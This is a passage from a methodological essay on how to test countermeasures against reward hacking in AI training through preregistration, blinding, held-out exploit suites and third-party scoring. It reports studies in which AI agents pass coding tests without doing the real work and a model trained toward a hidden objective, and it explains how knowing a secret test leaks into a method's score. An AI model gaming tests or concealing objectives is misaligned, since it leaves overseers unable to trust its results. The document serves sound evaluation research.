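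Fixing the measure of success early can make a large difference. In an earlier study of how widely posts spread on social media, Hofman and colleagues used the same data and type of model but varied how they posed the problem. Predicting whether a post would get at least ten reposts gave an accuracy close to 100%. Predicting the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who had tried both could have published the first result as a success and left out the second.

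Hofman and colleagues tried the protocol with six doctoral students, who each had a 90-minute session to build a model that predicted depression in teenagers from survey answers. One student registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. Three of the six said they would go back to the test data if the test result was disappointing, which would make the final score misleading if they didn't report it. Five saw benefits in the protocol. This small study looked at how people use the protocol and had no comparison group, so it can't show that the protocol makes results more accurate.

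The second form asks whether the researchers have "in any way previously accessed the test data". A team that had read a description of every exploit in its held-out test, but had never run the test, might honestly answer no. One student noted that it is hard to account for earlier exposure to test data, including through other people's research. The protocol also leaves the choice of model and training details open until the second stage, because an honest test on data the researcher has never seen doesn't require fixing them earlier. But when designers know the held-out exploits, the choices they make between the two stages can leak information about the test.

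### Building a method as exploration

Some researchers think preregistration is a poor fit for building models or methods. Richard Shiffrin, a psychologist known for models of memory, argued that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results and explanations found afterward. In language research, Socart gives the example of an exploratory study of how a multilingual model transfers what it has learned between languages. The researchers could hardly have listed in advance all the patterns that turned out to be interesting. Socart adds that if preregistration became a mark of quality, supervisors might steer their students toward safer questions.

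*Don't Interfere with my Art*, another post on Bayesian Spectacles, accepts that preregistration is less useful while researchers are still exploring. But when someone keeps adjusting a model until it fits a set of data, the fit shows little. The post recommends exploring freely and then running a preregistered test of the finished model on new data. Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers who can't predict the best settings could register how they will search for them instead.

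This answers most of the objection, because a team can develop a countermeasure by trial and error and still register a strict final test. The difficulty is deciding what counts as new data. In psychology, new data usually means answers from new participants, which nobody has seen. A held-out exploit family isn't new in that sense if the designers knew about it while they were developing the countermeasure.

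## What a preregistered claim about safety training would have to fix

Preregistration stops a team's choices from depending on the results, but not on what the team already knew when it wrote the plan. The plan's date shows that the team finished the method before running the test, but a claim about unknown exploits needs evidence that the team finished the method before learning what the test contained.

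### Three events and their order

At some point the team freezes the method, someone chooses the held-out exploits, and the designers learn which ones were chosen. These events can happen in three possible orders, because the designers can't learn the choice before someone makes it.

| Order | Could the choice of exploits have influenced the method? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze, choose, disclose | No | Whoever chooses may know the method and pick exploits that suit it |
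| Choose, freeze, disclose | Only through a leak or a good guess | Someone has to keep the secret for as long as the design work lasts |
| Choose, disclose, freeze | Yes | Registering the method doesn't remove the influence |

In all three cases, the team can freeze its method before running the test, so an ordinary preregistration doesn't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues' experiment with AI researchers included two of these cases. The experimenters froze each agent's write-up before its score came in, but the agents already knew the named benchmarks, so those scores belong in the last row. The score on the withheld benchmark belongs in the middle row. If designers choose the held-out exploits themselves, they know the exploits as soon as they choose them, so the only safe order is to freeze the method before choosing.

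Even in that order, someone who has read the method can pick exploits that suit it. To prevent this, someone can register a list of candidate families before the team freezes its method, then draw the test families from the list at random afterwards. The result is then right on average for the list, like the blind designer's score in the example of the twenty families, but not necessarily for exploits outside it.

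A method is frozen only when every part of it is fixed. Suppose a team finishes its detector in March, learns the held-out exploits in April and settles its checkpoint rule in May. Knowing the exploits could have influenced the checkpoint rule, though not the detector, and the score depends on both.

Disclosure is also permanent. Once a team has seen the held-out exploits, any method it designs later falls in the last row for those exploits, however carefully the team registers it. If the team publishes the exploits, the same is true for everyone who reads the paper.

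### The contents of a plan

A useful preregistration has to specify the choices through which researchers' knowledge of the test can influence the model, as well as the choices that determine the score.

| Part of the plan | What the team registers | What a vaguer entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and detector | The formula, the size of the penalty, the threshold, and the detector's full prompt or training examples | Widening the definition of hacking to cover a particular exploit |
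| Data | Every category of example, its share, and the examples or the script that generates them | Adding examples that resemble the test |
| Length and checkpoint | The number of steps and the rule for which checkpoint to keep | Stopping before the held-out exploit usually appears |
| Seeds | The number of runs with and without the countermeasure, and a promise to report them all | Leaving out a run that learned to hack |
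| Measure of success | What counts as a hack, how to average, and how large a reduction the claim needs | Picking the average that looks best |
| Designers' knowledge | The exploits each designer knew about, how well, and since when | Presenting a familiar exploit as an unknown one |

The number of seeds (random starting points for separate runs) matters because a countermeasure can work in some runs and fail in others, as ground-truth screening did in Wong and colleagues' longer runs. If the true failure rate is 40%, the chance that six runs all succeed is less than 5%. If the failure rate is 20%, it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

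Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with. The plan should therefore give the untreated runs the same length, number of seeds and tuning budget as the treated runs.

Researchers can easily leave the measure of success ambiguous without noticing. In Hofman and colleagues' trial of their form, some students named a standard metric but forgot to state whether they would report it for each class or averaged over classes. "The hacking rate" is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose a model hacks on 5% of 300 prompts from one exploit family and on half of the 20 prompts from each of three others. Its hacking rate is 12.5% averaged over prompts but about 39% averaged over families.

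The least familiar part of the plan is the statement of what the designers knew. They should write it when they freeze the method, before anyone tells them what is in the test. Because they won't yet know which exploits were held out, they have to list every exploit they have worked on or read about, and someone else then compares the list with the test. If they wrote it afterward, they would have to reconstruct what they had known before, already knowing which exploits were held out. The list can show that the designers knew an exploit, but it can't show that they didn't, because people forget what they have read.

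### A short example

A team has a countermeasure for coding tasks. A colleague outside the team has a private list of 20 exploit families that the training tasks don't expose. On 3 March, the team registers its finished method: a 4-point penalty with the judge's full prompt, fixed proportions of data, 400 training steps, the last checkpoint, and six runs with the countermeasure and six without. It will average the hacking rate over families and claim success if the average falls by at least 20 percentage points. The team also registers a list of the exploits it knows. On 10 March, the colleague draws five families at random and finds two of them on the team's list. The numbers below are invented.

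| Families | Hacking without the countermeasure | Hacking with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that the designers had listed | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Three that they had not | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| All five | 60% | 31% | 29 points |

The overall reduction of 29 points passes the registered threshold. It is also an unbiased estimate for the list of 20, because the colleague drew the families at random after the freeze. For exploits the designers had never considered, the 15-point reduction is the better guide, and it is below the threshold. Three families are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two familiar ones may have been easier to prevent. Still, without the designers' list, a reader would have seen only the overall reduction.

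The team should also have registered which reduction its claim depends on. Otherwise the team can look at both reductions and find a good reason to prefer the larger one.

If the colleague had announced the five families on 1 March, the team could still have registered a plan on 3 March, and it might have been as detailed as this one. A reader comparing the two plans might not have been able to tell which was written with knowledge of the test.

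### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a form for studies that use language models as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers who use it register the exact model version, the sampling settings, every prompt word for word, the prompt and version of any judge model, and how they will handle refusals.

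To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates toward it. The experiment had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. In some versions the models showed more anchoring than people usually do, in some they showed none, and in others their estimates moved away from the anchor. A researcher could truthfully report consistent anchoring in three models from different companies and leave out the versions that gave other results.

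The template's most relevant requirement here is a history of pilot tests. Researchers must disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they used during development, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Vaccaro doesn't consider trying fifteen prompts misconduct, but thinks readers need to know about it, since the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected result. Researchers must also confirm that they haven't started collecting data.

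Neither part would reveal that a team knew its held-out exploits if the team had never run the test, and nor would Hofman and colleagues' question about access to test data. To cover leakage through the researcher, the form would need another question about what the designers knew. It would also need entries for training. Vaccaro's catalogue of researcher degrees of freedom includes the choice between a fine-tuned model and a base model, but not the loss, data mixture or stopping rule used to produce the fine-tuned one. That omission is reasonable in a form for experiments on finished models.

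Vaccaro allows plans in stages if researchers write the rules for moving between stages in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. This would transfer well to safety training, where runs often go wrong in ways that researchers have to fix, as when a heavy penalty makes a model's answers useless. A team could register that it will halve the penalty and restart if more than a tenth of answers to the training tasks are unusable by step 100. It could then rescue a failed run without making a new decision after learning the exploits.

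### What happened to one detailed plan

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports a large preregistered study of how AI models' safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that might give it tools, have a second copy criticize its answers, or split its task into parts. The study covers evaluation, not training. Gringras planned 52,340 evaluations of five models, then added a sixth model and analysed 60,112 evaluations after excluding 2,696.

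The plan listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom and called for 1,000 to 2,000 analyses. Gringras's main robustness check varied three choices, giving 18 analyses, and a broader check varied nine, giving 384. The main result held up well in these analyses. Splitting tasks into parts lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 percentage points, and all 18 main analyses found a significant reduction.

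The registered test of sycophancy didn't measure a safety property, because its questions turned out to be about facts, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras wrote an addendum with new questions, in which a user expresses strong opinions before asking for the model's view, and kept the old questions as a control.

Preregistering the measure had not made it valid. A team testing a countermeasure could make a similar mistake by registering exploits that the untreated model hardly ever uses. EleutherAI's Qwen 3 32B, for example, hardly ever used exploits when nobody prompted it to hack. Someone outside the design team should check how often the untreated model uses the registered exploits before the test begins.

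Scoring caused another problem. Gringras had registered that a language model would judge whether answers to one benchmark were refusals, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search instead. Over 11,622 responses, the two methods agreed only modestly (0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. In one case, it showed a fall of 14.2 points where the language model showed a rise of 3.6. The plan didn't prevent the switch, but it gave Gringras a rule to return to and let readers see that the earlier version had departed from it.

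Even multiple-choice answers needed a scoring rule. The model Llama 4 tended to reason at length before answering, and taking the last valid answer in its response instead of an earlier one raised its score on a bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a small side study, a program that looked for capital letters mistook the word "I" for an answer. This produced a 48-point difference between two scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. Gringras found the error by reading the responses, after varying the statistical analysis hadn't revealed it. A plan for a reward-hacking test should therefore include the scoring code, and someone should still read a sample of the transcripts.

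In Gringras's study, the main results suggested that splitting a task lowered scores partly because it removed the multiple-choice options. Gringras then designed an experiment to compare question formats and froze the design before collecting any of its 4,400 responses. The paper still labels this experiment exploratory because earlier results had prompted it. By the same standard, a countermeasure's score on held-out exploits is exploratory if its designers learned those exploits before freezing it.

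### How often outsiders check

A plan is worth more if people outside the team test the claim, because they can choose new exploits after the freeze. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in some depth.

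With only ten papers, the 95% interval for the share with an independent check runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that such checks can't be common, which is fair if "common" means more than about a quarter of papers. Navaie also coded all ten papers alone. The full study, still in progress in July 2026, will cover at least 30 papers and use a second coder.

The measure probably also misses some checks. Other researchers usually replicate a result after the paper is published, so the paper can't cite those replications. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group. But the published scores average about 0.6 on a scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (meets the standard), which suggests that some of those teams had at least made checking easier. The pilot is reasonable evidence that alignment papers have seldom had an outside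 check by the time they are published, but weak evidence about how many ever get one.

### Costs, and the case for registering only the last run

Preregistration takes time, and Vaccaro accepts that researchers will sometimes have to report an analysis they now consider poor. The models may also change before the work is finished. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because a different version of Google's Gemini had produced them.

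Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need it more, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. The same applies to training small models, which is also fairly cheap. With a large model, a developer may be able to afford only one training run, and no plan can then show how much the result varies between runs. The developer can still register the method and limit the claim to the model it trained.

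Navaie would scale the requirements to the claim. Exploratory work would need no preregistration, while a claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures would need an independent replication or a hostile test. Navaie also notes that if only one laboratory meets these requirements, it falls behind its competitors. Conferences could prevent this by making such checks a condition of acceptance, and funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets to pay for them.

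A team testing a countermeasure gets most of the benefit of preregistration by registering only the final run. This adds little work because the team needs no plan while it develops the method on the training exploits.

Vaccaro discusses the objection that researchers could use this approach to search widely, register only the version that worked, and present the result as a strict test. Vaccaro would therefore require them to report the history of their pilot tests. The objection is serious when the final test resembles the earlier ones, because the search may have fitted the method to both. It is much less serious when someone draws the exploits at random after the method is frozen, because the researchers couldn't have used that draw in their search. If the designers already knew the exploits, a longer search gives them more chances to find a method that suits the test, so readers need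 the search's full history.

The team would also have to report every final run it registers. Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of passing the held-out test. If a team registers ten such methods, each with a fresh draw of exploits, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A public registry lets readers count the attempts.

A company that doesn't want to publish its method before it has a result can still preregister, because the main registries let researchers keep a dated plan private until they are ready to release it. It could also publish a hash, a short string calculated from a file, which changes if the file does. Navaie recommends hashes for showing that released files haven't changed, and a company could use one to prove later which prompts, data and code it had frozen. It should publish only one hash for each claim, because with hashes of twenty versions on record,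 it could wait for the exploits and then reveal whichever version was best suited to them.

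## Keeping the held-out exploits from the people who design the method

Preregistration records a team's decisions, even those it made because it knew the held-out exploits. Blinding keeps information from the people whose choices it could influence. In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor the people giving the treatment know who is getting the placebo. Many particle physicists have also used forms of blinding since about 1990.

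### Blind analysis in physics

*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman, opens with the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add two numbers on a blackboard and tap out the sum with a hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and the horse failed. Onlookers had been unknowingly giving the horse cues to the answer.

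Physicists may influence their own measurements just as unwittingly. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. One explanation is that researchers kept looking for errors until their result was close to the accepted value, and then stopped. Klein and Roodman looked for this pattern in four quantities from particle physics, and found that measurements tended to be closer to earlier published averages than to the modern values. They didn't consider the effect striking, and noted that an undiscovered flaw in a shared technique could also produce it.

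Even slight biases can add up. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, a physicist applies ten selection rules to 2,500 background events, and each rule should keep 90% of them. If each rule keeps 1% more than it should in the region where a signal would appear, the surplus is about 10%, or three standard deviations, which is enough to look like a discovery. Klein and Roodman add that it would take effort or luck to bias every rule that much. Designing a countermeasure also involves many choices, and each could be biased slightly toward the held-out exploits.

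Physicists have found several ways to hide a result from themselves. In the 1930s, Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass with an apparatus that needed an angle of about 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to make the angle close to that but not exact, and couldn't calculate the ratio until he learned the actual angle. In the KTeV experiment, which measured a small difference between matter and antimatter, software added a secret random number to the result, and the researchers removed that number a week before the announcement. In searches for rare decays, physicists often hide the part of the data where the signal would appear and use the rest to decide their selection rules.

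In a 2015 essay in *Nature*, the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis, in which a computer alters the data so that researchers don't know their results until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). Inside Higher Ed reports that the two thought the method especially promising for biology, psychology and the social sciences.

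Blinding can slow the work down, delay some checks until the end, and lead researchers to miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare decay of the pion, a short-lived particle. An earlier experiment had put the rate below about one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing background noise. Then they heard that another laboratory had found a rate of about one in 10,000. When they looked in the right place, they saw a clear signal that they could have seen on the first day.

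### What has to stay secret

The physicists in these examples knew what they were measuring and hid only the answer. Training researchers can do the same by hiding the held-out scores until the method is finished, which prevents score feedback. To prevent leakage through the researcher, someone also has to keep the method's designers from knowing which exploits are in the test.

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers separated knowledge in this way. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the models that rate answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the first group had trained it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, while the others could also examine its weights and training data.

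Because the investigators didn't know the model's objective, they couldn't choose a technique to suit it or stop searching because they had reached the answer they expected. Both are risks when researchers test an auditing technique on a flaw they planted themselves. But the separation also meant that the people who knew most about the model couldn't take part in the search, and that the four teams couldn't repeat the search on the same model once they knew its objective. Four teams are also too few to give a reliable success rate.

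### A separate team picks the exploits

A laboratory testing a countermeasure could divide its staff in the same way, with one team choosing the held-out exploits and another designing the method. The ARC Prize Foundation did something similar while preparing its latest benchmark of unfamiliar games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it hired researchers to build harnesses (software that runs around a model) for three of the games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to see.

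With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked on, so the harness apparently carried over to one new game but not the other. The foundation's conclusion that a harness's performance on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones is too strong for this example. But if the designers had known about the second game, they could have adapted the harness to it, and nobody would have learned that the original version failed on it.

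Colleagues may give away the held-out exploits in a meeting, in a shared code repository or by asking whether the detector covers a particular file. The designers may also guess which exploits the other team picked, because both teams have read the same papers. Similarly, the AI agents in the August 2026 experiment could have guessed a withheld benchmark.

### A third party returns one score

An outside organization is less likely than colleagues to reveal the exploits in conversation. It can keep the test suite, run each finished model on it and report a single number. ARC Prize (2025) describes a competition with this arrangement. During the contest, the leaderboard showed scores on a semi-private set of puzzles. After the contest closed, the organizers scored the entries once on a separate private set. Teams had to publish their solutions before seeing those scores, so they couldn't revise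 or quietly withdraw a method after a disappointing result.

If a model runs on its developer's servers, the test tasks pass through those servers, which is why the organizers call one of their sets only semi-private. Entries for the private set had to run without internet access, which ruled out commercial models that are available only online. A company testing a countermeasure would similarly have to choose between handing over its model's weights and running the secret tasks on its own servers.

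Each use of the suite also reveals something about its contents. If the third party reports only pass or fail, each answer reveals at most one bit. By the information bound discussed earlier, one answer about a suite of 13 exploit families could inflate the next method's score by up to 16 percentage points on average, and ten answers could inflate it by up to 52. Actual inflation would probably be much lower, but the third party should still limit the number of attempts and replace families it has used often. Reporting a separate hacking rate for each family would reveal the suite's contents much faster.

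### Exploits found after the freeze

A team can freeze its method and then test it on exploits that other people discover later, which the designers can't have studied. The *Terminal Wrench* collection, which Bercovich and colleagues released in April 2026, could be used to test a countermeasure frozen that March. They told AI agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without doing the work. After more than 40,000 attempts they had 395 candidate tasks, which a second, more thorough round narrowed to the final 331.

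The collection's date shows that the particular exploits were new to the public, but their mechanisms could be old. About 62% of the hacks involve programs that pass the tests without any real logic, which any specialist would have known about before April. Only 12% involve replacing or altering system programs or standard code libraries. A team using the collection should therefore have someone sort the exploits by whether anyone had described the mechanism before the freeze, and report the two groups separately.

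The model should also be older than the collection. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* points out that two of the OpenAI models it tested came out after the public ARC games, so they may have seen material about those games in training. Applying a countermeasure from March to a model trained in October would create the same problem, because the model may have seen exploits published in between.

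New exploits are unlikely to run out soon. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had AI models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. An attack counted if the attacker's program passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Some of those differences may be harmless, but when Rajan counted only differences on inputs that the bug report described, the newer model still succeeded well over twice as often (21.8% versus 8.2%).

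A team could freeze its method and wait for a stronger attacker to come out, but someone would have to check the exploits it reported. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 the correct fix, 31% of the exploits it reported were actually that fix.

### What happened to ARC-AGI's private sets

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the longest-running secret tests considered here. Their organizers have scored competition entries on private puzzles since 2020, yet they now believe that AI models have overfitted to the first two versions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, attribute this to the private puzzles being too similar to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how it could happen. A developer has a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions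 of puzzles, the model has practised on some that closely resemble the private ones, even though neither it nor the developer has seen those.

The evidence that this happened is limited. It rests partly on Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code, described earlier. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such overfitting helped or tell whether it was deliberate.

Comparing public and private scores doesn't settle whether a system has overfitted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that scores were 10–20% lower on private sets, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covered reported both. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that was tuned on the public evaluation puzzles and scored 76.1% on them and 72.9% on the semi-private set. Its developers took this as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 puzzles in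 each set, however, the standard error of the difference is between five and six points, so the true gap could be zero or more than ten points. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles will also do well on both sets, so even a gap of zero wouldn't rule out the kind of overfitting that worries the organizers.

For the third version, the organizers published 25 fairly easy games and kept back 110 that work in mostly different ways. This seems to have had some effect. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the third-placed entrant in a contest that ran until June found the public games an unreliable guide to the hidden-set leaderboard.

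Scores on the private sets have since risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. On the third version's semi-private games, the best model scored 0.5% at the launch in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September. The September test used a harness that let the model carry forward its own notes, so the last two scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, practice on near-copies of the public games is a less likely explanation for this rise, because the hidden games have so little in common with the public ones.

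A secret suite of exploits could fail in the same way as the early ARC sets. A team could use the published catalogues to generate thousands of variations on known exploits and train against all of them. If the secret suite were drawn from the same catalogues, this training would probably cover most of it, even if the team knew nothing about its contents. The model would be better protected against those kinds of exploit, but its score would be little evidence of how it handles other kinds. Whoever assembles the suite should therefore include exploits that work differently from the published ones.

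### Guesses, hidden faults and small teams

Designers may be able to guess what is in a secret suite, and a team can measure how well they guess. Suppose a third party holds five exploit families from a public list of 20. When the designers freeze their method, they write down the five they expect. By chance they would get 1.25 right on average, and would get four or more right only about 0.5% of the time. If they got four right, the suite was largely predictable. The third party can prevent this by drawing the families at random.

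A more serious objection is that outsiders can't check a secret test. Rajan could find faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks and tests are public. Faults in how organizers run a test matter too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) disputed the official results for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed the set-up so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed it when it grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI could demonstrate this to everyone because the game was public.

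One solution is to publish the suite after using it. In an early contest for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept three games private until submissions closed, then released them so that entrants whose agents hadn't been selected for scoring could run the games. Publishing the suite lets anyone inspect it, but it can't serve as a held-out test again. If the holder wants to keep using the suite, a second outside group could inspect it in confidence, although readers would then have to trust both groups.

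Engineers may also object to hiding a known flaw from the people who could fix it. But the secrecy only needs to last until the test. Afterward, the team can learn the exploits and fix the model before releasing it, while reporting the score from before the fix as its evidence about unfamiliar exploits. Similarly, Klein and Roodman see no reason for physicists to publish a result they know is wrong just because the analysis was blind. Physicists can correct the result, as long as the paper states which changes came after the unblinding.

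Some teams are too small to have one group design the method and another keep the exploits. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that blinding requires at least two parties, one to hide the data and another to plan the analysis. A researcher working alone can't forget exploits they have already studied, but they can freeze a method and then test it on a collection of exploits they haven't opened. Two small teams can also keep exploits for each other.

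### A crossover experiment

With a slight change, such an exchange could also measure how much knowing about the test inflates a score. Teams A and B start with the same model, training tasks and budget. Team A receives a description of exploit set 1, and team B receives one of exploit set 2. Neither set appears in the training tasks, and neither team sees any held-out scores. After both teams freeze their methods, an outsider tests each method on both sets.

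Let *S*<sub>A</sub>(1) be the share of hacking attempts that team A's method prevents on set 1, and similarly for the others. The leak is the average advantage on the known set:

leak = ½ {[*S*<sub>A</sub>(1) − *S*<sub>A</sub>(2)] + [*S*<sub>B</sub>(2) − *S*<sub>B</sub>(1)]}.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Advantage on the known set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, which knows set 1 | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
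| Team B, which knows set 2 | 50% | 54% | 4 points |

The leak is the average of the two teams' advantages, (24 + 4)/2 = 14 points. Neither team's advantage alone gives this figure, because set 1 is easier to defend against. If the leak is the same for both teams, set 1 is 10 points easier, which adds 10 points to team A's advantage and subtracts 10 from team B's. Averaging cancels this difference. Differences in general skill don't affect the result either, because the calculation compares each team only with itself. Team B's method is slightly better overall, averaging 52% against team A's 50%, but a test on set 1 alone would have put team A ahead by 12 points.

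One pair of teams isn't enough, because team A might happen to be good at the kind of exploit in set 1. The organizers should assign the sets at random and repeat the experiment with many pairs. If the estimate typically varied by 15 points from pair to pair, nine pairs would bring its standard error down to 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a leak of 14 points. Detecting a leak of 5 points would take about 36 pairs.

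Eighteen human teams would be expensive, but eighteen AI agents working for 48 hours each would cost about $3,500, at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues estimated. The exploits would have to be unpublished, or the agents might remember the set they weren't supposed to know. Designers who were told that the experiment was about leakage might avoid using what they knew, so the organizers should give them the ordinary task of building a countermeasure that generalizes, and include the description of the held-out exploits among their background papers.

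The two sets should have no flaws in common. Otherwise, knowing one set would help with the other, and the estimate would be too low. Even with separate sets, the estimate combines the benefit of knowing some exploits with the harm from neglecting the rest, which a team may do if it concentrates on those it knows. A third team that knows neither set would help separate the two effects. Suppose its method prevents 52% of attempts on set 1 and 42% on set 2, an average of 47%. Teams A and B average 58% on the sets they know and 44% on the sets they don't. If the three teams were equally skilled, knowing a set would have raised the average by 11 points on that set and lowered it by 3 points on the other.
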